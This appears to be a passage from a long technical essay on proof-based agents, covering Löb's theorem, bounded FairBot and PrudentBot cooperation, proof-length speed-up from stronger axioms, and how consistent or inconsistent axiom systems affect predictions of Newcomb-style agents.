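Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and suppose for the moment that they can search proofs of any length. If C has a proof, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and C is true. This implication, □C → C, can be proved in PA from the FairBots' code. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C. Levine (2026) gives the argument in this form in *Math for AI safety* and calls the result "deeply surprising".

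It may still seem that the proof of C has nowhere to start. The proof of Löb's theorem supplies the starting point, in four steps:

1. Construct a statement Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C", or in symbols Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). The statement refers to itself by much the same technique that lets a program write out its own code.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can verify that proof, so PA also proves □Ψ. From Ψ and □Ψ together, PA proves C. So if Ψ has a proof, C has one too.
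3. If C has a proof, C is true, because the FairBots act on it. So if Ψ has a proof, C is true. But this is exactly what Ψ means, and so we have proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ now has a proof, step 3 gives C.

This argument relies only on the fact that the programs cooperate when they find a proof. It avoids the regress because it doesn't require tracing one program's search into the other's.

### Fitting the proof within the limit

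A program that can search proofs of any length cannot exist on a physical computer, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for limited proofs. Let □ₖφ be the statement that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. His theorem, for a formal system S and a length limit f(k), is:

If S proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold above which S proves p(k) for every k.

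The limit f(k) must grow fast enough for the argument to fit within it. For two FairBots with limit k, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate with each other, and f(k) is k. S can prove the required implication from the code, because a FairBot will find a proof if one of at most k characters exists.

The four steps are the same as before, but now we also track the length of the proof. The general argument, which covers every k at once, has a fixed length. Applying it to one particular k means writing k down, which takes about lg k binary digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. For a limit of a billion characters, this is 30 digits. Step 2 adds more length because S has to prove that a certain proof exists, which takes longer than giving the proof. Critch and colleagues assume that this multiplies the length by no more than a constant. The total is then a fixed number of characters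 plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than k once k is large enough. A proof of cooperation is therefore short enough for each FairBot's search to reach.

The two programs in this case have equal limits, whereas an early predictor has a smaller budget than the agent. Critch extended the result to different limits m and n by having each program add to its limit an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code. Without the allowance, a program with a small limit might be unable even to state what its opponent will do, because the opponent's code contains the number n.

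For unequal limits, p(k) is the statement that the two programs cooperate for all limits m and n above k. If p(k) has a short proof, applying it to a particular m and n adds only a few multiples of lg m and lg n to its length. Both programs can then find the resulting proof that they cooperate, so they do cooperate, and p(k) is true. The bounded theorem then implies that the programs cooperate whenever both limits are above some threshold.

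The allowance can be small compared with the opponent's limit. If step 2 multiplies lengths by a constant, an allowance of seven times the square of the length of the opponent's code meets Critch's condition. For an opponent that searches proofs of up to 10^100 characters and has a code of 2,000 characters, the allowance is 28 million characters. A program that searches proofs of up to 28 million characters plus its own limit m can then correctly predict this opponent if m is above the threshold.

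*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms this result for equal limits in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also replaces the assumption about step 2 with a theorem. In the paper's system, PA with two added symbols for the actions, the length of the proof needed for step 2 is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the original proof. Proving this theorem took about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of Lean. Language models wrote most of the code, but this does not affect its validity, since the checker accepts only correct steps.

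A polynomial of degree 16 is enough because it applies to proofs that are very short compared with k, but such a high degree suggests a very high threshold for k. For a limit of a billion characters, lg k is about 30, and 30^16 is about 4 × 10^23, far more than a billion. (lg k)^16 falls below k only when k is above 10^32. These figures leave out the constants, and the true requirement may be much lower than the bound.

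Nobody has computed the threshold. Levine lists this as an open problem and writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with two simple programs and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. He also refers to a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument, so the original seems to have needed correction. The machine-checked results cover only programs that share a limit, so the result for unequal limits, which matters more for an early predictor, has less support.

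### The cost of finding a proof

A predictor may need a lot of computation to find even a short proof. Critch and colleagues' version of FairBot goes through all strings in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a proof. With an alphabet of 100 printable characters, each additional character multiplies the number of possible strings by 100.

A predictor that searched blindly for the short proof would need more steps than the counting program takes to reach 10^100. There are about 1.7 × 10^100 strings of 333 bits, or roughly 50 characters, and a formal proof that has to quote the program would hardly fit into that length. Blind search takes fewer steps than running the program only when the program runs for far longer, for example when it counts to a number that has a million digits but a short description.

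Checking a proof, by contrast, takes time roughly proportional to its length in a well-designed system. Critch and colleagues note that if the search began with the proof of mutual cooperation, both FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second. The bounded theorem does not depend on the order of the search. A predictor can therefore avoid almost all of the computation if someone gives it the proof, or if it has good rules for where to search. Software for formal proofs already uses such rules, and Critch and colleagues conjectured that two FairBots built on that software could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

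Rules for searching help only if there is a short proof to find. The counting program has one because every round is like the last, so a proof by induction can cover them all. If an agent scrambles a hundred-digit number a trillion times before it decides, the rounds may share no pattern that induction can use, and the shortest proof of its decision may have to write out every step of the run.

### When the search finds nothing

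A predictor that finds no proof still has to make a forecast, so it needs a default. FairBot's default is to treat the opponent as a defector. Critch and colleagues also describe a program with the opposite default, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if its proofs are limited to 10 characters, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

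A larger limit does not always help. Duclaux and colleagues showed that when FairBot meets CUPOD with the same limit, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, however large the limit is. In their system, swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. It also turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Neither program finds a proof, so each acts on its default assumption about the other, which is wrong in both cases.

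In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's default when it finds no proof determines which agents it mispredicts. LaVictoire's predictor leaves the opaque box empty when it cannot prove what the agent will do. If its proofs are sound, it is right about every two-boxer and wrong only about the one-boxers for which it finds no proof. With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, one-boxing pays more on average if the predictor's accuracy on one-boxers and its accuracy on two-boxers sum to more than 1.001. Its accuracy on two-boxers is 1, so it needs to recognise only more than one one-boxer in a thousand.

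A one-boxer that the predictor cannot recognise gets nothing, however good that average is. Because the predictor leaves the box empty by default, an agent gains by one-boxing only if its code makes the decision easy to prove. Critch and colleagues make the same observation about FairBot, which rewards opponents only for cooperation it can verify, so a cooperator whose code is too complicated to analyse gets nothing. If the predictor filled the box by default, agents with complicated code would benefit instead, because they could take both boxes and still find the million.

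A proof search can fail to predict an agent even when the agent's behaviour is simple to work out. Duclaux and colleagues describe AntiBot, which searches all proofs up to length k for a proof that it will itself defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Any such proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the proof system is sound, no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. Proving that it defects therefore takes more than length k, though a much longer proof can do so by going through the whole failed search.

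A predictor can have the same difficulty with an agent that is not contrary. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It identifies CUPOD by searching for a proof that its opponent has CUPOD's code. This search fails against FairBot, so the program cooperates. But to predict this, FairBot must prove, within its own limit k, that a search with limit k finds nothing. If it could, the proof system could prove in about k symbols that none of its proofs up to roughly length k leads to a contradiction. Whether the system can do this is an open problem.

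Duclaux and colleagues studied 12 programs and settled 69 of the 78 pairings among them. The other nine depend on questions of this kind. The designers of PrudentBot, a more demanding relative of FairBot, met the same obstacle and gave part of its search stronger axioms. Anyone who assumes the system is sound can also easily predict that AntiBot will defect, but the system cannot prove its own soundness.

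## What does a predictor gain by assuming stronger axioms?

Anyone who assumes that AntiBot's proof system is consistent can predict in a few lines that AntiBot will defect, while a proof inside that system has to be longer than AntiBot's search limit. Gödel announced a general theorem of this kind in 1936. A stronger logic proves new statements, but it also has far shorter proofs of some statements the weaker system could already prove, which logicians call speed-up. This helps a predictor because it can use a proof only if the proof fits within its budget.

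### A short sentence with an enormous proof

The standard example of speed-up is the following sentence:

"This sentence has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex of symbols."

A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Nobody could write it out, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, but the sentence can name it briefly as 10^(10^100). The sentence refers to itself by the same technique as the statement Ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem. PA proves it, but only at enormous length:

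1. Suppose PA had a proof of the sentence with fewer than a googolplex of symbols. The sentence would then be false, and PA could show this by checking that proof. PA would therefore prove both the sentence and its negation.
2. So if PA is consistent, every PA proof of the sentence has at least a googolplex of symbols, and the sentence is true.
3. PA does have a proof, because it can go through every string with fewer than a googolplex of symbols and check that none of them proves the sentence.

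PA plus Con(PA) can prove the sentence without going through the strings. PA can already prove, by the reasoning in step 1, that PA is inconsistent if the sentence has a proof below the limit. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom immediately rules out such a proof, which is what the sentence claims. The googolplex appears in this argument only by name, so the proof would be hardly any shorter if the limit were a million.

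AntiBot turns the sentence into a prediction problem. Suppose AntiBot searches for a PA proof of at most a googolplex symbols that it defects, and defects exactly when no such proof exists. A predictor that uses only PA would need more than a googolplex symbols to prove that AntiBot defects, but one that also assumes Con(PA) can use the short argument.

Gödel's own theorem compared PA with second-order arithmetic, which also has variables for sets of numbers, and then compared each higher order with the one below it. For any computable function f, some statement has a proof of some length L in the higher system but none of length f(L) or less in the lower one. Buss points out in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel counted the steps of a proof rather than its symbols, and that he never supplied a proof of the theorem. Mostowski in 1952 and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in 1971 proved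 it for symbols, the measure that matters to a predictor.

No computable function limits how much a new axiom can shorten proofs, provided PA does not already prove the axiom. Pudlak (1998) gives Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument for this in *The Lengths of Proofs*. Let α be a statement that PA does not prove, and suppose that some computable function f did limit how much α can shorten proofs. Take any statement φ and consider "α or φ". Once α is an axiom, "α or φ" has a trivial proof whose length depends only on the lengths of α and φ. So if PA proves "α or φ", it has a proof no longer than f allows, and a program could decide whether PA proves it by searching every PA proof up to that length. But PA proves "α or φ" exactly when PA plus the negation of α proves φ, and no program can decide this for every φ. So no such f exists. The argument does not assume that α is true, so a false axiom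 can shorten proofs just as drastically.

Speed-up also occurs for statements that do not mention proofs. Harvey Friedman found an example about trees, meaning points joined by branches that grow from a root. His statement is that for some number n, every sequence of n trees in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 points contains a tree that fits inside a later one. This has a short proof in second-order arithmetic. PA proves it too, but the shortest proof in PA is at least 2^2^2^... long, a tower of a thousand 2s. A tower of only five 2s has 19,729 digits.

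### Proving that a system has no short contradiction

The googolplex sentence is closely related to a simpler family of statements. For a formal system T, let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof in T of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If T is consistent, it can prove Con(T, n) for each n by checking every string of up to n symbols. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 100ⁿ strings to check.

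Pudlak showed that PA and ZFC have proofs of these statements that are much shorter than listing strings, with length at most polynomial in n. PA cannot define truth for all statements of arithmetic, but it can define truth for statements up to any given complexity. It can then prove that the axioms up to that complexity are true, that the rules of inference preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. A proof of n symbols cannot contain a statement of complexity greater than n, so it cannot end in 0 = 1.

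There is also a limit to how short such proofs can be. Friedman in 1979 and Pudlak in 1986 proved that, for any consistent and sufficiently strong T, there is a number ε above zero such that

every proof of Con(T, n) in T has more than n^ε symbols.

The argument resembles the one for the googolplex sentence, with n as the limit. A sentence stating that it has no proof of up to n symbols cannot have such a proof. But it follows from a statement like Con(T, n) in a few more lines, so a short proof of that statement would give a short proof of the sentence. Pudlak later raised the bound to a multiple of n/(log n)² for a version of logic with an extra rule for naming objects.

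Once Con(T) is an axiom, Con(T, n) has a very short proof. Con(T) rules out contradictions of any length, so the proof only has to substitute the number n, and its length grows in proportion to log n. In T alone, a proof of Con(T, 10^100) needs roughly 10^95 symbols, if Pudlak's later bound also holds for ordinary logic and its constant is not tiny.

Suppose an agent searches every PA proof of up to 10^100 symbols for a contradiction, and one-boxes if it finds none. To prove that the agent will one-box, a predictor has to prove that no such contradiction exists, a statement written Con(PA, 10^100). A predictor that assumes Con(PA) can do this with a proof short enough to store and check, but the shortest proof from PA alone may be far too long for that.

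Less is known about the opposite case, where the agent has the stronger axioms. Suppose the agent searches for contradictions in PA plus Con(PA), while the predictor has only PA. Logicians conjecture that PA has no polynomial-length proofs that such searches fail. According to *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, the general question is wide open. But Pavel Hrubeš has constructed a pair of systems in which the weaker one has such proofs for the stronger, and PA has them for PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened form of Con(PA).

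### Reasoning about proofs without finding them

Few agents spend their time looking for contradictions, but many of those in this literature search for proofs about other programs. LaVictoire's 2015 post on agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor includes a lemma for reasoning about them. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that a program A stops within a certain number of steps and answers either 1 or 2. Then ZFC also has a short proof that

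A answers 1 if and only if PA proves that A answers 1.

Suppose first that A answers 1. PA can prove this with a proof that lists every step of the run. ZFC only has to prove that such a proof exists, and the argument is the same whether A runs for a thousand steps or 10^100.

Now suppose PA proves that A answers 1. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so A does answer 1. The soundness proof forms the set of all whole numbers, then shows that PA's axioms are true of it and that the rules of inference preserve truth. This proof cannot be carried out in PA because PA has no definition of truth that covers all its own statements.

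The lemma needs only Con(PA). If A answered 2, PA would have a step-by-step proof of that answer, so a proof that A answers 1 would make PA inconsistent. But PA alone is not enough when A answers 2. If PA could prove "if PA proves that A answers 1, then A answers 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the false statement that A answers 1.

LaVictoire uses the lemma in a version of Newcomb's problem where one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. A simpler example shows what a predictor can gain from the lemma. Suppose a program W tests whether a certain 12-digit number is prime by trying divisors up to a million. The agent could run W, but instead searches every PA proof of up to 10^100 symbols for one showing that W outputs "prime". It one-boxes if it finds such a proof and two-boxes otherwise. The predictor cannot repeat the search, but it can run W.

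If W answers "prime", PA has a step-by-step proof that it does. The proof is long but far shorter than 10^100 symbols, so the agent will find it and one-box. A predictor with only PA can reason this way too.

If W answers "not prime", the agent could find a proof of "prime" only if PA were inconsistent. A predictor that assumes Con(PA) can therefore forecast two-boxing with a short proof. Without that assumption, it needs a much longer one. Any statement follows from a contradiction in a few more lines, so a proof that the agent's search fails is almost a proof that PA has no contradiction of up to 10^100 symbols. Friedman and Pudlak's lower bound on the length of such proofs then applies.

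### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these conditions hold:

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
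2. PA plus Con(PA) proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

Otherwise PrudentBot defects. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and if PA is sound, PrudentBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

The DefectBot test needs the stronger axioms because it requires proving that a search for a proof will fail. FairBot defects against DefectBot unless PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, but PA plus Con(PA) can, so it can prove that FairBot defects. The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Once an opponent such as FairBot has passed this test, PA proves mutual cooperation by Löb's theorem.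 LaVictoire and colleagues note that if both searches used PA, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself.

An outside predictor may need still stronger axioms. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot searches for a proof of a false statement in PA plus Con(PA), which LaVictoire and colleagues call PA+1. To prove that this search fails, the predictor can assume that PA+1 is also consistent, which gives PA+2. Each later system in the sequence adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent. For any two programs in their paper, one of these systems is enough to prove how the programs play against each other.

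These programs can search proofs of every length, so no computer could run them. LaVictoire and colleagues expected their theorems to hold also for searches with suitable limits. Critch and colleagues were less certain in 2022 and listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since constructed one. Their program runs both searches in the same formal system with the same limit k, and they proved that it defects against CooperateBot whenever k is large enough.

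They could not determine whether two copies of it cooperate. Each copy would have to prove, within k symbols, that the other's search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Whether such a short proof exists depends on the same open question about short consistency proofs as their nine unsettled pairings. Pudlak's results do not answer it. The polynomial upper bound allows a length of k², which is too long, and the lower bound of k^ε allows the square root of k, which would fit. If the proof fits, the copies cooperate with each other and with FairBot; otherwise, both sides defect in both pairings.

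Duclaux and colleagues remark that programs with limited budgets can be given a larger budget but not a stronger system, which is true in their framework because every program uses the same system. But a bounded PrudentBot could also be given PA plus Con(PA) for the DefectBot test, as in the original design. The length of the proof that the other copy's search fails would then grow only with log k, so the proof should fit easily within the budget. Copies would then be likely to cooperate, although a full proof would still have to check the lengths in the rest of the argument.

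### Trusting what the agent proves

So far, the predictor has forecast only what the agent will do, but it could also forecast whether the agent's conclusions will be true. Suppose an agent will search for a PA proof that one of two programs produces the larger number, then bet on that program. A predictor that cannot repeat the search can forecast that the bet will win only if it can infer that a statement is true from the fact that PA proves it, without seeing the proof.

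PA cannot provide this trust. By Löb's theorem, it proves "if PA proves S, then S" only for sentences S that it also proves. By Gödel's second theorem, it cannot prove even its own consistency, Con(PA), unless it is inconsistent. The proof of that theorem uses a sentence G, which is the googolplex sentence without its length limit. The googolplex sentence has an enormous proof in PA, but G has none unless PA is inconsistent. If PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove G.

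The same limit applies to every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, including PA plus Con(PA) and ZFC. ZFC proves that PA is sound, but it does not prove its own consistency. A predictor can add Con(ZFC) as an axiom, but the resulting system cannot prove its own consistency either, so at some point the predictor has to assume that its axioms are safe.

How much the predictor has to assume depends on what the agent proves. Con(PA) is enough to trust what PA proves about the output of a program that is certain to stop, because PA can also prove the right output by following the program's steps, and a proof of a wrong output would contradict that. But Con(PA) is not enough to trust a PA proof that a program will eventually stop. If the program runs forever, no finite part of its run shows that the proof was wrong, so the predictor needs an assumption closer to soundness.

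A predictor may be able to prove that the agent will find a theorem without being able to prove the theorem within its own budget. Suppose the agent searches PA proofs, with no limit, until it finds one of Con(PA, 10^100). Pudlak gives a short argument in PA that such a proof exists. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including this one. If PA is consistent, it can prove the statement by checking every string of up to 10^100 symbols. So a predictor with only PA can quickly forecast that the search will succeed. But to prove Con(PA, 10^100) itself, the predictor would need a proof at least as long as Friedman and Pudlak's lower bound. If it could trust PA's proofs without seeing them, it could go straight from the short argument to the theorem.

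An agent has the same difficulty when it designs a more capable successor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call the study of how to reason reliably about agents smarter than the reasoner Vingean reflection. Suppose the designer reasons in PA and wants a successor that acts only when PA proves the action safe. The designer cannot foresee each proof, so it needs the general principle that an action is safe whenever PA proves it safe. PA can prove this principle only for actions it can already prove safe. A designer that reasons in ZFC can trust a successor that reasons in PA, but if every generation had to be justified this way, each would need weaker axioms than the one before, however much more it could compute.

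### Where stronger axioms give no known help

The decisions of most of the agents above depend on whether a search for a proof fails, and a single assumption about consistency rules out a vast number of possible proofs at once. But neither Con(PA) nor the axioms of set theory provides any known shortcut for predicting an agent that applies a cipher a trillion times and decides by the last digit of the result.

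If an agent runs for N steps, stronger axioms can shorten the proof of what it does by at most the length of PA's step-by-step proof, which is at most polynomial in N. Gödel's theorem therefore allows unlimited shortening only because some short programs run for an enormously long time. Stronger axioms also don't help against a contrary agent that has enough steps to run the predictor.

Nobody has shown that stronger axioms cannot help with the cipher. Pudlak writes that logicians can prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements or for natural statements in very weak systems. He adds that even if some natural statement were proved to have no feasible proof in set theory, it might have a short proof once the consistency of set theory is added as an axiom. But without an actual proof, a predictor can do no better by assuming ZFC than by assuming PA.

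## How can stronger axioms make a prediction false?

A false axiom can shorten proofs as much as a true one, so a predictor that chooses its axioms carelessly might find a short proof of a wrong forecast. But if the agent is an ordinary program that finishes, this can happen only when the axioms are inconsistent. To see why, suppose the agent stops after t steps and one-boxes.

1. Even very weak axioms prove that the agent one-boxes. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has only seven axioms about zero, successors, addition and multiplication, and no induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Q can settle any particular case of a question that some program always answers. One such question is whether a given number encodes a complete run of the agent that ends in one-boxing.
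2. PA, which contains Q, also proves that the agent does not two-box, because a run can end in only one way. Q can prove this too if one words the statement with some care.
3. If a system contains these axioms and also proves that the agent two-boxes, it proves both a statement and its negation. It is therefore inconsistent.

In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Aaronson uses the same fact to prove J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 improvement of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. He reasons that if a machine rejects its input, a consistent system cannot prove that it accepts, because running the machine would expose the contradiction in a finite time.

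This argument does not require the axioms to be true. Someone who regards the infinite sets of ZFC as a useful fiction can still rely on a ZFC proof that an agent one-boxes, provided ZFC is consistent. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to justify the mathematics of the infinite in a similar way, by proving that it never leads to a contradiction.

The argument also covers some general statements. Suppose a predictor proves that an agent one-boxes whatever the amount in the transparent box. If the agent in fact two-boxes when the amount is $900,000, Q can prove that one case by following the run, so the predictor's axioms are inconsistent.

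### Consistent systems that prove falsehoods

PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is consistent but unsound, and it can prove that a program stops when the program actually runs forever. In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson describes a program that lists the proofs of a formal system and stops if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1. Run on PA, the program never stops, assuming PA is consistent, but PA plus the negation of Con(PA) proves that it stops.

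For each number n, this system also proves that the program has not stopped by step n, since Q can check the first n steps. A person who trusted the system would always expect the program to stop later. Running the program for any finite number of steps would never prove that person wrong, which is why the falsehood never leads to a contradiction.

Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built an explicit program of this kind for set theory. Aaronson describes it in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, with 7,918 states. The machine runs forever if a certain theory stronger than ZFC is consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever, so adding the axiom "this machine stops", which is very probably false, creates no contradiction.

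Consistency guarantees little about such programs, as a theorem by the logician Joel David Hamkins shows. Yan Sheng (2024) states the theorem in *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency*. There is a single program P such that, for any function f from whole numbers to whole numbers, P computes f in some model of PA. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold, and it may contain extra "infinite" numbers after the ordinary ones.

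PA plus "P outputs 7 on input 0" is therefore consistent, and so is PA plus "P outputs 8 on input 0". If P stopped on input 0, its output would be the same in every model, by the three-step argument above. So P runs forever on every input. A consistent system can prove any output for P, although it can never prove a wrong output for a program that stops.

Aaronson turned this contrast into a computing task called consistent guessing. The guesser receives a program that either answers true or false or never stops. It must give the program's answer if the program stops, and may say either "true" or "false" if it never stops. No program can do this in every case. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that even a program with access to a device that could do it would be unable to determine, in every case, whether another program stops. In that sense, being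 right about every program that stops is weaker than being able to tell which programs stop.

### Agents that ask whether a proof exists

Some agents in this literature are not ordinary programs. In Demski's puzzle about logical time, the agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether a statement has a proof of any length. Consistent axioms can lead to a false forecast for such an agent.

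Suppose the agent asks the oracle whether PA has a contradiction, then one-boxes if the answer is yes and two-boxes if it is no. If PA is consistent, the oracle answers "no" and the agent two-boxes. But a predictor that uses PA plus the negation of Con(PA) proves that the agent one-boxes. This prediction is wrong even though the agent finishes and the predictor's axioms are consistent. The earlier argument fails because Q cannot confirm the oracle's "no" by a finite calculation.

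Q could confirm a "yes", because it can check the proof that the oracle refers to. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that no proof exists when one does, but it may prove that one exists when none does. Axioms used to predict agents with oracles must also be 1-consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as not proving any false statement of roughly the form "there is a number with property P", where P is a property that a program can check.

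The asymmetry matters for the axioms that predictors most often add, such as Con(PA). If Con(PA) were false, Q could prove that PA is inconsistent, so PA plus Con(PA) would be inconsistent too. In contrast, PA plus the negation of Con(PA) can be consistent even when that negation is false.

### A contradiction too long to find

Suppose a predictor's axioms are inconsistent, but the shortest contradiction is too long for anyone ever to write out. The predictor reads only short proofs, and how well this protects it from the contradiction depends on how long the agent runs.

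Let L be the number of symbols in the shortest contradiction. Suppose the agent one-boxes after t steps, and some proof of m symbols leads to the false conclusion that it two-boxes. Copying out the agent's run gives a proof that it one-boxes, whose length p(t) is at most polynomial in t. If we join the two proofs and add a few lines, c symbols in all, to show that the agent cannot do both, we get a contradiction. No contradiction has fewer than L symbols, so m + p(t) + c is at least L, and

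m ≥ L − p(t) − c.

For example, let L be 10^15 and let p(t) be t², and ignore the few extra lines.

| Steps the agent runs | Length of the step-by-step proof | Minimum length of a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10^12 | about 10^15 |
| 30 million | 9 × 10^14 | 10^14 |
| 100 million | 10^16 | no minimum |

A predictor that reads only proofs of up to a billion symbols is safe from false predictions about the first two agents. That limit doesn't protect it with the third, even though a proof of the contradiction is still too long for it to read.

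The bound improves if the agent's decision has a proof shorter than the step-by-step one. The output of the program that counts to 10^100 has a proof of a few pages, so a false proof about that output would have to be almost as long as the shortest contradiction. The protection is weakest for late agents whose decisions have no such shorter proof. These agents are already the hardest to predict.

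In an extreme case, a predictor adds to PA the false axiom "this agent returns 1", when the agent actually returns 2 after 10^12 steps and its run has no shortcut. The predictor can then prove the false forecast in one line. Deriving a contradiction takes about 10^12 steps, because proving that the agent returns 2 requires following the whole run. A predictor limited to a million steps will never find the contradiction. At a billion steps a second, the agent finishes in about 17 minutes, and its output shows that the axiom was false.

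A predictor might search for a proof of the opposite forecast before announcing a forecast, to avoid this error. This works if both proofs fit within the budget. It fails in the example because the proof that the agent returns 2 is about a million times too long.

### Inconsistent systems that are safe to use

An inconsistent system can nevertheless be reliable for short proofs. In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh studied what he called almost consistent theories, which Buss describes in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*. Parikh started with PA and added a new property F, meant to express that a number is small enough to reach in practice. He added axioms including these:

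1. F holds for 0.
2. If F holds for x, it holds for x + 1.
3. F does not hold for θ, where θ is some particular enormous number.

He also excluded F from the induction axioms. With induction, one could quickly prove from the first two axioms that F holds for every number, including θ. Without it, one can still prove F for 0, then 1, then 2, and eventually θ, which contradicts the third axiom. The system is therefore inconsistent, but this derivation of the contradiction is very long.

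Sazonov (1995) describes a version where F also holds for the sum and product of any two numbers that have it. Repeated squaring then gives 4, 16, 256 and so on, so θ must be much larger to rule out a short contradiction. Here θ is a tower of powers of 2 with 2^1000 levels. Silver (1998), in *unsurveyability*, quotes Sazonov as saying that the shortest contradiction in such systems is longer than about 2^1000, or 10^301.

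Parikh also proved that if the system proves a statement of ordinary arithmetic (one that does not mention F), and the proof is short enough compared with θ, then PA already proves that statement. Carbone (2000) writes in *Cycling in proofs and feasibility* that sufficiently short proofs in the theory can only prove true statements of arithmetic.

A predictor could therefore use Parikh's system to forecast even a very late agent. The statement "this agent one-boxes" does not mention F, so a short proof of it is as reliable as PA. Unlike the general bound, this protection does not weaken as t grows, but it depends on what the extra axioms are about. Parikh's axioms are false only about F, which has nothing to do with agents, whereas the axiom "this agent returns 1" is false about the agent the predictor has to forecast. The shortest contradiction can be long in both cases.

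The predictor would also have to know that L is large. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, imagines a sceptic called Ulphia who may not see meaning in the usual claim that PA is consistent. He suggests that she might still accept a proof, from principles she trusts, that no derivation of a contradiction in PA has n or fewer symbols, where n is near the limit of what anybody could write out. Such a proof would convince her that looking for a contradiction is a waste of time.

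If Ulphia trusts only axioms much weaker than PA, such a proof may be too long to show her. Logicians conjecture here too that no polynomial-length proofs exist. Chow points out that if they are right, any proof she could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. A predictor that doubts its stronger axioms then could not use short proofs from weaker ones to rule out long contradictions in the stronger ones.

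### Consistent extensions that contradict each other

Adding an axiom to a consistent system makes it inconsistent exactly when the system already proves the axiom's negation. So a system that neither proves nor disproves a statement has two consistent extensions, one with the statement and one with its negation. If PA is sound, Con(PA) is such a statement for PA. PA plus Con(PA) and PA plus the negation of Con(PA) are then both consistent, even though they contradict each other.

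Rosser found a sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove, assuming only that PA is consistent. Aaronson words it as "For every proof of this sentence in F, there’s a shorter disproof", where F is the formal system. If PA proved the sentence, one could search the finitely many shorter strings for a disproof, and either result would show that PA is inconsistent. The same kind of search works if PA disproves the sentence. One can therefore add either the sentence or its negation to a consistent PA without creating a contradiction.

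Suppose one predictor uses PA plus Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, and another uses PA plus the negation of Con(PA). Each system is consistent, so any forecast it proves about an ordinary agent that finishes is correct, and the two predictors can never prove conflicting forecasts about such an agent. Combining their axioms gives a stronger system, but it is inconsistent and proves every forecast.

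Adding a true axiom to a consistent system can make it inconsistent. Let S be PA plus the negation of Con(PA). If PA is consistent, so is S, and Con(S) is true. But S proves that PA has a contradiction, and any contradiction in PA is also one in S, so S proves the negation of Con(S). Adding Con(S) to S therefore produces an inconsistent system. PA plus Con(PA) is consistent if PA is sound, but the consistency of PA alone would not be enough to show that.

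### Strong systems that proved inconsistent

Logicians have several times proposed a strong system and later learned that it was inconsistent. The best-known case is Gottlob Frege's. In the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he set out to derive arithmetic from logic, using an axiom that in effect gave every property a set of the things that have it. In June 1902, while the second volume was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it is not, so the axiom leads to a contradiction. Frege added a repair in an appendix, but it also failed.

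The contradiction takes only a few lines to derive, but nobody noticed it for nine years. Frege's theorems about whole numbers were still correct. Later logicians found that he could have derived them from a weaker principle about when two collections have the same number of members, and that this principle is consistent if second-order arithmetic is. An inconsistent system proves every falsehood, but a person who uses it for ordinary purposes may never encounter one. A machine that searches through all proofs in order of length will eventually reach a contradiction, and from there it can prove any forecast in a few more lines.

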